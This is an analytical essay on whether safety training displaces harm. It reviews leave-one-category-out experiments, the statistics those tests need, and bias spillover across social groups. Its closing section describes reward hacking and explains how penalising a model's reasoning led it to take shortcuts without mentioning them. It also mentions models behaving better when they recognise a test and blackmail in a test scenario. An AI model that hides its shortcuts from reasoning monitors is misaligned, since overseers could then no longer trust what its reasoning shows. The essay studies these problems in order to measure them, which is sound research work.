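The prediction also depends heavily on $\alpha$. For the same data, it was 46.9% at $\alpha = 1$, 52.1% at $\alpha = 2$ and 1.1% at $\alpha = 3$, where the addition is strong enough to turn the output into nonsense. Wang, Xu and colleagues report the best result over a range of values, but a developer who doesn't yet know the true rate can't choose $\alpha$ that way. The method might help flag datasets for a closer look, but it can't replace the control.

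### Leaving one category out

A control separates the effect of the harm examples from the effect of training in general. The strong claim, that a harm rose *because* the safety data left it out, needs a further test. The evaluator trains two matched models. The first gets safety data covering every category. For the second, the evaluator replaces one category's examples with the same number from the other categories. The invented figures below are rates of the omitted harm.

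| Before training | Control | Category included | Category left out | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% | 30% | the omission led to a rise |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 30% | safety training raised the harm, whether or not the data named it |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 30% | further training of any kind raised the harm |
| 20% | 22% | 5% | 12% | transfer, though weaker than training on the harm itself |

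Only the top row supports the claim that safety training caused the harm to rise. In the bottom row, leaving the category out reduces protection by seven points, but the harm is still rarer than before training.

The omitted category has to be absent from the safety training data, which is hard to ensure because many requests belong to several categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a careful procedure, developed for a different kind of experiment. A judge model gives each example every label that applies, and the researchers keep examples that have one label but not the other, then check them by hand. They clean the test prompts the same way.

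No published experiment appears to have run the full test on a text-only language model whose starting rate of the omitted harm was low enough for a rise to show. Two studies come close, and in both that rate fell.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Each version was trained on the same 5,000 ordinary examples plus 500 images from their safety data. One set of 500 was sampled at random, and the other had everything related to privacy removed. The version trained without privacy examples still stopped answering harmful prompts about privacy altogether. Before safety training, LLaVA had answered 73% of the test prompts that included unsafe images.

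Some of this may be general caution rather than an understanding of privacy. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refuses almost everything scores well. In a related test, the model answered 91% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions before fine-tuning and 42% after fine-tuning on the safety data alone. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples brought the figure back up to 81%.

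Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used a seven-billion-parameter text model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. They trained each copy on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples, whose safe answers followed one of four ethical outlooks. The safety examples covered a broad mix of harms for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

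| Harm tested | Before training | Broad mix | Harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (trained on harassment only) | 97.6% | 8–14% | 32–44% |
| Misinformation (trained on illegal acts only) | 90.7% | 3–24% | 13–29% |

The ranges cover the four outlooks. For chemical and biological harm, the model was clearly less protected when training left the category out. But the starting rate was 97.6%, so it could rise by at most 2.4 points. A fairer test of the strong claim would start from a model that already refuses most harmful requests, as most released models do.

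*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), by contrast, found a large rise in harm but did not test whether the omission from the training data caused it. The paper reports training Gemma-3-27B to give the same answers under pressure as without it. One version learned to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but its attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

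A copy trained by the same method against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) ended at 51%, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the rise. But the training data differed, and the comparison has no control trained on neutral examples. It also lacks a version trained on the calmness data with refusals of harmful requests added, which would show whether the absence of refusals caused the rise. Across the three training runs, seven of the nine scores for behaviours that a run did not target improved and two got worse.

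Leaving out unsafe text can also do damage earlier, during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports attack success rates measured after a further round of harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 43.8% with pretraining on only the safest text, compared with 38.8% on unfiltered text. Adding unsafe material rewritten in a safer form lowered it to 33.6%. Filtering also leaves a narrower collection of text, which may account for part of the difference.

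### How many prompts are enough

Suppose an evaluator tests 44 harm categories and training has changed none of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference anyway, so the evaluator should expect about two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

Small rises also take many prompts to detect. If a harm goes from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, and each model answers its own set of independent prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

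$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level. The first $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.1211 / 0.0009$, or about 1,055 prompts.

The Bonferroni correction guards against false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 44 categories, 1.96 becomes 3.25 and the number of prompts rises to about 2,260 per category, or nearly 100,000 per model for the whole set. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies it to 408 comparisons. An evaluator can also choose a few adjacent harms in advance, and the theory of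 squeezing suggests picking answers that were already likely before training. (If neither model ever gives a harmful answer, the test can only put an upper limit on the rate.)

The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but twenty paraphrases of one request are not. Miller shows that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, which is like having a ninth as many questions. Several answers to one prompt aren't independent either. Del Pinal and colleagues' significance tests count five answers per prompt as five separate results, which overstates their precision, but the falls they found are far too large for this to matter.

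When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where their results differ. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that got a safe answer before training and a harmful one after, and $c$ the number that went the other way. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for small samples, with a correction of one:

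$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and after a Bonferroni correction for 44 tests the threshold is about 10.6. Suppose harmful answers go from 50 to 80 out of 1,000 prompts. If 40 prompts became harmful and 10 became safe, the statistic is 16.8, which is above both thresholds. If the two models' answers were unrelated, about 76 prompts would become harmful and 46 safe. The totals would be the same, but the statistic would be 6.9, which is below the corrected threshold.

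*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) shows that the test gets more powerful as the models agree on more items. The figures here are for a rise from 5% to 8% with one answer per prompt.

| Significance level | Unrelated answers | Same prompts, results differ on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,055 | about 430 |
| 5% divided by 44 | 2,260 | about 915 |

When models give several answers per prompt, Miller recommends averaging each model's scores on a prompt and analysing the differences between those averages. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

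That example is a reason for some caution about the 4.1-point rise in Qwen3-14B. That test also used ten answers per prompt, and its reported rates are consistent with 200 prompts. The real threshold was probably lower than Miller's figure, which assumes only a moderate correlation between the two models, because a fine-tuned copy should resemble its original more closely. However, the table of results gives no margin of error.

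In a very small category, a single prompt can create an apparent displacement. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested WildGuard, a model that flags harmful requests, on 22 categories. Ordinary fine-tuning left its failure rate for physical harm at 0%, but adding a defence intended to preserve safety raised it to 10%. The paper attributes the rise to too few physical-harm prompts in the defence's data. This explanation is a version of the strong claim. But if the category had ten prompts, the rise is one prompt, and McNemar's statistic is zero. Adding physical-harm prompts to the defence's data and repeating the test would have been more convincing.

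### Other reasons for a measured rise

Even a statistically solid difference may come from the judge model's errors rather than a change in the tested model's harmfulness. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, and the true rate of harmful answers is 5% both before and after training. If training changes the model's style so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers instead of 2%, the measured rate rises from 6.4% to 9.3%. A judge whose error rates stay the same usually shrinks a real difference but doesn't create one. To check whether the error rates changed, people can label a sample of answers from the models before and after training without knowing which model wrote them.

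A model may also become more capable. Del Pinal and colleagues' judge counts an answer as safe if it gives only general information without usable details. A model that tries to help with a harmful request but does it badly can therefore pass, then fail after training that only improved its answers. The model is then more dangerous in practice, but no more willing to help.

Training can make a model refuse fewer requests of every kind. In tests by Zong and colleagues, the share of unsafe questions that the Vicuna language model answered rose from 9.5% to 26.5% after developers trained it on image tasks to make LLaVA. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions it answered rose by almost the same amount, from 74.0% to 91.2%. The extra unsafe answers are a problem, but they come from a general drop in refusals. An evaluator studying one omitted harm should therefore also test harmless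 prompts that resemble the harmful ones, to check whether the model is refusing less in general.

A model can answer more requests without causing more harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to be as helpful as it safely could be. The second was at least as safe in every harm category and gave more helpful answers. A judge that counts every non-refusal as harmful would probably have scored the second model as more dangerous.

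Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If safety training makes this recognition rarer, measured harm goes up even though behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. If recognition becomes more common, the results can hide a real rise. Evaluators can use a judge model to count how often each version's reasoning mentions being tested. This count misses anything the model doesn't write down, and training can increase what it leaves out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports this effect in a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning.

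### Tracing a rise to a training stage

If a harm rose between pretraining and release, the evaluator still has to find the stage responsible. To do this, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual data. It then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas, recognition of tests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 real user prompts.

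The two versions of each model scored about the same throughout, so the later stages had little net effect on these measures. The researchers conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. One reader pointed out that they didn't report results for the pretrained models without fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two stages. Another suggested that the safety training in Gemini's reinforcement learning may just have been weak. The researchers don't extend the result to other model families, and they warn that many of the problems flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms.

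In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) looked for the responsible examples within the fine-tuning stage. One behaviour it traced was blackmail in a contrived test scenario, which Gemini 3 Flash showed after fine-tuning and Olmo 3 did not. Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity, so it may not have been capable enough. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, paired with either the original answers or answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with the originals.

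They then changed only the examples for the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the originals removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think similar behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones. This complicates leave-one-category-out tests, because an omitted category can still influence the model through related examples. Keeping the prompts and swapping the answers avoids this problem, although it tests something slightly different.

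Blackmail became more common when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, the safety collection in Olmo 3's data, and kept the original answers everywhere else. This happened even though the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. Gemini's answers to several other small groups of prompts had a similar effect, so the likely cause is something in how Gemini answers rather than the training against the harms in WildGuardMix.

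## When a model is trained against one bias, what happens to the others?

Research on social bias has some of the best before-and-after evidence on the side effects of training, because bias benchmarks already sort their questions by the group involved. A researcher can train a model against gender bias alone, then test it for bias on race, age or religion with the same kind of questions. In these experiments, some of the other biases fall, many barely change, and a few rise.

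### Training against gender bias alone

Paraschou and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions. Half are ambiguous, like the earlier one about two preschool teachers, and their correct answer is always "not answerable". The other half are disambiguated. The disambiguated preschool question adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man. A model can therefore fail by guessing without evidence or by ignoring evidence it has.

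The researchers trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 7,694 DPO pairs made from 3,847 gender questions. Each question has one correct and two wrong choices, so it produced two pairs. The researchers then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on the rest of BBQ. Questions about transgender people counted as a separate category, which left nine categories that the training did not target.

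Accuracy on both kinds of question combined rose in all nine categories for all three models. The average gain was 13.0 percentage points for Mistral, 5.9 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. Most of the gain came from disambiguated questions, where the averages were 25.3, 11.5 and 5.0 points, respectively. On ambiguous questions, the average gains were only about 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points, and accuracy fell in some categories. The table shows the changes on ambiguous questions, with statistically non-significant changes in brackets.

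| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | +10.8 | +19.8 | (+0.6) |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | (+3.9) | (+0.7) |
| Religion | (+0.9) | (+2.4) | +2.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | (+0.9) | (−0.8) | +1.2 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
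| Sexual orientation | (−0.2) | −5.6 | (−0.2) |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

(Two of the Qwen figures, for transgender identity and sexual orientation, are recalculated from the study's own totals, because the printed starting values don't fit them.)

Of the 27 results for untargeted categories, 14 are significant gains, 8 show no clear change and 5 are significant losses. Gains were also the most common outcome on the questions where the losses appeared.

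Physical appearance is the only category where accuracy fell significantly in all three models, from 88.8% to 77.8% in Mistral, from 57.6% to 43.3% in Llama and from 88.1% to 85.7% in Qwen. Llama's losses on sexual orientation and disability are less certain, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, and neither is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests. Even the stronger results are probably less certain than they look, because BBQ's questions come from only 325 templates (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026, *ImplicitBBQ*) and many are near-copies.

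Paraschou and colleagues measured only accuracy, so an unfounded guess that follows the stereotype counts the same as one that goes against it. The models made more unfounded guesses about physical appearance after training, but the results don't show whether those guesses became more prejudiced.

### A new habit of answering

The study had no control trained on neutral questions, so the format of the training data may explain part of the change. About a quarter of the training pairs came from disambiguated questions and penalised "not answerable", which is always wrong on those questions but correct on every ambiguous one. A model that simply became more likely to name someone would improve on disambiguated questions and get worse on ambiguous ones. Physical appearance fits this pattern, since accuracy on its disambiguated questions rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points in the three models.

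But accuracy on race rose for both kinds of question in all three models, so a general readiness to answer can't explain why accuracy fell on physical appearance and not on race. Perhaps models are more likely to treat a description of someone's body as evidence than a mention of their race, though the study doesn't test this.

Formatting explains a little of Mistral's result. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and the accuracy figures exclude those replies. If they are counted as wrong, its accuracy drop on the physical appearance questions shrinks from 11.0 to 7.6 points. Llama answered all 788 of these questions in the right format before and after training, so its larger drop has some other cause.

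Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the format. Training another copy on BBQ-style questions that have nothing to do with social groups would help separate the two.

### Debiasing finished models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara covered more models and methods. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias each time. They measured all four biases after each of the 160 experiments.

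All four methods act on finished models:

- Logit steering finds a direction in the model's hidden embeddings that corresponds to a bias, such as the average difference between "he is" and "she is", and removes it in one late layer.
- Activation patching, as the study uses the term, removes the same direction in the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the bias, with examples.
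- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.

None of them is safety training in the usual sense, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

The test, StereoSet, gives the model an opening sentence and three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is irrelevant. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for instance, the irrelevant continuation is about dogs. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items where the model finds the stereotyped continuation more likely than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference. The coherence score, which StereoSet calls the language modeling score (LMS), is the percentage of items where at least one of the two relevant continuations is more likely than the irrelevant one. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

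$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

The combined score rose significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. It fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases.

The combined score can fall even when bias falls, so these figures don't show how often an untargeted bias got worse. Suppose a model starts with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, which gives an ICAT of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 56 and coherence to 78, ICAT falls to 68.6, even though the model is less biased. Chand and colleagues plot the changes in stereotype scores separately, and many interventions that reduced the targeted bias increased another. They don't report how many untargeted stereotype scores rose or fell.

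Lost coherence probably explains much of the damage. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in the smaller ones. Targeting race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points on average, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16. If harm were moving from the targeted bias to the others, profession should have done better when it was the target. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that BiasEdit significantly reduced coherence in every model tested. The paper's own method lowered stereotype scores by 12 to 16 points while changing coherence by at most 1.42, so debiasing doesn't have to cause this loss.

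Three of the four methods also usually failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Logit steering lowered the targeted stereotype score in 35% of experiments, activation patching in 42.5% and prompt debiasing in 45%, while BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5%. When a method fails to reduce its target, a rise in another bias is a side effect of disturbing the model, and removing a random direction might have caused the same rise. The study has a baseline for every model but no random-direction control.

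Chand and colleagues found the largest spillovers, both good and bad, in religion. They suggest that religion is closely tied to other topics in the training data, but they also point out that StereoSet has few items on it. With 78 items on religion and 976 on race, one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and 0.1 for race. Such a small sample would tend to produce large swings in both directions anyway.

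### When other biases fall too

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that a method targeting only gender and race bias also improved scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The paper applied the method, called HEIMAT, to BERT, ALBERT and TinyBERT, three small models of an older type that fill in missing words.

The test used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group mentioned. A score of 50 again means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. BERT's overall score went from 60.5 to 51.9, and TinyBERT's from 58.2 to 46.2. TinyBERT's score ended closer to 50 but below it, meaning the model now preferred the anti-stereotyped sentences. A method that lowers every score would help as long as most scores start above 50, but it could introduce the opposite bias in a category that starts near 50.

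Both this study and Chand and colleagues' explain side effects by shared representations, the idea that a model stores gender, race and other social concepts in overlapping ways, so changing one affects the rest. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that training on one example has more effect on cases the model treats as similar. This explanation of transfer is plausible, but it can account for almost any result unless there is a way to predict the direction of each effect.

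In Paraschou and colleagues' results, training against gender bias improved accuracy on ambiguous questions about race more than on those about transgender people in all three models, even though the transgender questions ought to be closest to gender and so benefit most. The two categories started at similar accuracy, so a ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the difference. The models may have learned less about gender than about when a question has an answer, which would also help with race. Categories that seem similar to a person may also be less similar inside the model.

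### The same bias in a less visible form

Training can also reduce a bias in one form and leave it in another. A bias is overt if it appears when the prompt names the group, and covert if it appears when the prompt only hints at the group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used a method from sociolinguistics to test language models for covert racial bias. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English and had 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, predict what the writer of each was like. The prompts never mentioned race. Unmatched tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

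When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top words for writers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

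To test the effect of training on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt rating rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the covert rating did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The strength of the covert stereotypes rose slightly, but again not significantly. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "can exacerbate the discrepancy" between the two forms. This is correct, but the discrepancy grew because overt bias fell while covert bias persisted, not because bias moved from one form to the other. The comparison is also loose, since the two released models may differ in other ways.

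Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test of word associations. The model receives a mixed list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and has to put one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$, the score is

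$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

where $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words stereotypically linked to each name. The score is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, and 0 if each gets an even mix.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models that had been trained on human feedback, and on average the models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, yet in one example it paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white". When it had to recommend a Black and a White candidate for a secretarial and an executive job, it also more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time. The researchers tested only finished models, so the results don't show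 whether training had increased the covert bias.

### A covert bias that rose

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They used 9,232 prompts in matched overt and covert forms. The overt prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver. The covert prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

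| Test | Unbiased result | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Covert: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The 27-point rise in covert bias suggests displacement but doesn't establish that safety data caused it. Post-training includes much more than safety data, and the study did not include a version of the model that learned to follow instructions without safety data. The starting model answered the overt questions at close to chance. If it was also partly guessing on the covert test, any training that taught it to do such tasks consistently could have brought out an association it already had.

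The result also depends on what the words refer to. When the covert prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the trained model gave the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased 50%. When the prompt explicitly identified the words as colours, the rate was 93.6%, about the same as in the main test. The model may therefore have been linking a dark colour with bad things rather than judging people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. This standard is reasonable for output that people will see, but it makes the result weaker evidence of hidden prejudice.

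Their explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as referring to race, so what it had learned about avoiding racism didn't apply. To check this, they took the hidden embeddings of the two words from the covert prompts in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The post-trained version leaned towards colour, while the version before post-training leaned slightly towards race.

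They then fine-tuned the trained 8B model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about racial groups. None of the examples was a word-association task. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, covert bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, overt bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ's race questions from 46.5% to 26.4%. This transfer from a small amount of data supports their explanation. A small drawback was that the model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they fine-tuned all the layers, that figure reached 16.8%.

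### Later tests

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on later models, using 15 stereotypes. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after writing out their reasoning. An unbiased model would score 0 on this test.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
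|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four models still had a clear covert bias. Reasoning cut it by more than two-thirds in the GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in the other two. The GPT result compares two separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Reasoning helped most with stereotypes about race and guilt, and hardly at all with skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" have ordinary meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' account, since a model can't correct for a racial stereotype if it doesn't interpret the words as being about race.

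Covert bias seems to be larger than overt bias on some tests and smaller on others. To test covert bias, Vedula and colleagues rewrote BBQ questions so that a habit or feature identifies the group. Llama 3.1 8B declined to guess about a man called Mohammed but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day. Across the open-weight models they tested, covert bias on ambiguous questions was more than six times overt bias. Covert bias was worst for caste and mildest for gender. Developers may have trained more against gender bias than against caste bias, but the study doesn't examine the training data. In contrast, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found about 40% less bias on covert questions than on overt ones. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias on both kinds.

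Dialect bias has also outlasted the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three generally rated the standard English versions more favourably. The difference grew when the models saw both versions together, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. In that setting, naming the dialects made it larger still in two of the models, so overt bias had not gone away either. (Naming a dialect is a milder prompt than asking about African Americans directly, as Hofmann and colleagues did, so the two results don't strictly conflict.)

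Kondapally and colleagues then trained the Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The training used tweets rated one at a time, and in that setting the difference between dialects shrank for about half of the traits. When the model compared two tweets side by side, which it had not been trained to do, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Most of these changes were small, and the study had no control model trained on unrelated ratings, so the eight increases are weak evidence of displacement.

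## Does penalising misconduct in a model's reasoning lead it to conceal the misconduct?

In experiments at Google and OpenAI, penalising misconduct in models' written reasoning led them to conceal it. The models mentioned their shortcuts less often but kept taking them. This resembles the way covert biases survive training against overt ones, but concealed cheating is easier to measure because a program can often check whether a model cheated on a task even if the model never mentions it.

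### Reward hacking in plain sight

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, often using another model. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

One kind of misconduct that shows up in the reasoning is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, study it with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the test or the target. Let $R_{\text{proxy}}$ be 1 if the test passes and $R_{\text{true}}$ be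 1 if the answer is correct. A reward hack is then any attempt with

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

Models sometimes state such shortcuts openly in their reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces reasoning from OpenAI models in training, including one that was stuck on a failing test, described the simplest way around it and concluded "Let's hack." *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls this explicit hacking and distinguishes it from implicit hacking, in which the reasoning looks plausible but masks the shortcut. The two are adjacent harms that differ only in visibility, and a penalty on the reasoning covers only the explicit one.

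A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard coding task and gets one point for passing the tests. Five attempts fail and one solves the task. Three pass by a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, and one passes by a shortcut that it doesn't mention. In the version of GRPO that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, training pushes each attempt up or down by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

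$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The table gives the advantages with no penalty, with a one-point penalty for mentioning a shortcut, and with a one-point penalty for taking one.

| Attempt | Number | No penalty | Penalty on mentioning | Penalty on taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Solves the task | 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
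| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning makes training reinforce unmentioned shortcuts more strongly than before, and as strongly as real solutions. The model need not intend to deceive. Attempts that happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning score higher, so training makes them more common. Penalising the model for taking shortcuts works as intended, provided that the penalty catches every shortcut.

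### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes something close to this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

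The share of hacks that went unmentioned could have grown without their number growing, if mentioned hacks became rarer. The two sets of figures together allow a rough estimate of the change, taking the total number of hacks at the start as 100 and assuming that hacks increased in line with the associated features of the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
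| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The assumption is crude because the features are only signs of hacking, but the conclusion that unmentioned hacks increased doesn't depend on it much. The total number of hacks would have had to fall by 69% for the number of unmentioned ones to stay level, and the features suggest that the total rose.

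The estimate also suggests that the 61% fall in telltale terms overstates how much more the model concealed its hacks. Mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, so the model apparently still mentioned most of its hacks but used fewer of those terms.

To test whether the penalty caused the fall in mentions of hacking, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden and so no longer under direct pressure. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably did cause the fall, as Google concludes.

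Displacement in the strict sense also requires that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned hacks. Judging that requires the total number of hacks in the comparison run, as well as the number mentioned. Suppose the total there also grew from 100 to 126 while the number mentioned stayed at 89. The comparison run would then end with 37 unmentioned hacks, and the penalty would account for only 9 of the 35 extra ones in the penalised run. If the model in the comparison run instead kept mentioning the same share of its hacks, that run would end with only 14 unmentioned ones, and the penalty would account for nearly all of the rise. The Gemini run is therefore good evidence that unmentioned hacks increased, but weaker evidence about how much of the increase came from the penalty.

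Gemini models may also be unusually prone to concealing misconduct when it is penalised. Cheng points out that they score higher than OpenAI's models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest of all current models. A model with more control could presumably learn more easily to leave misconduct out of its reasoning, although the test doesn't measure this.

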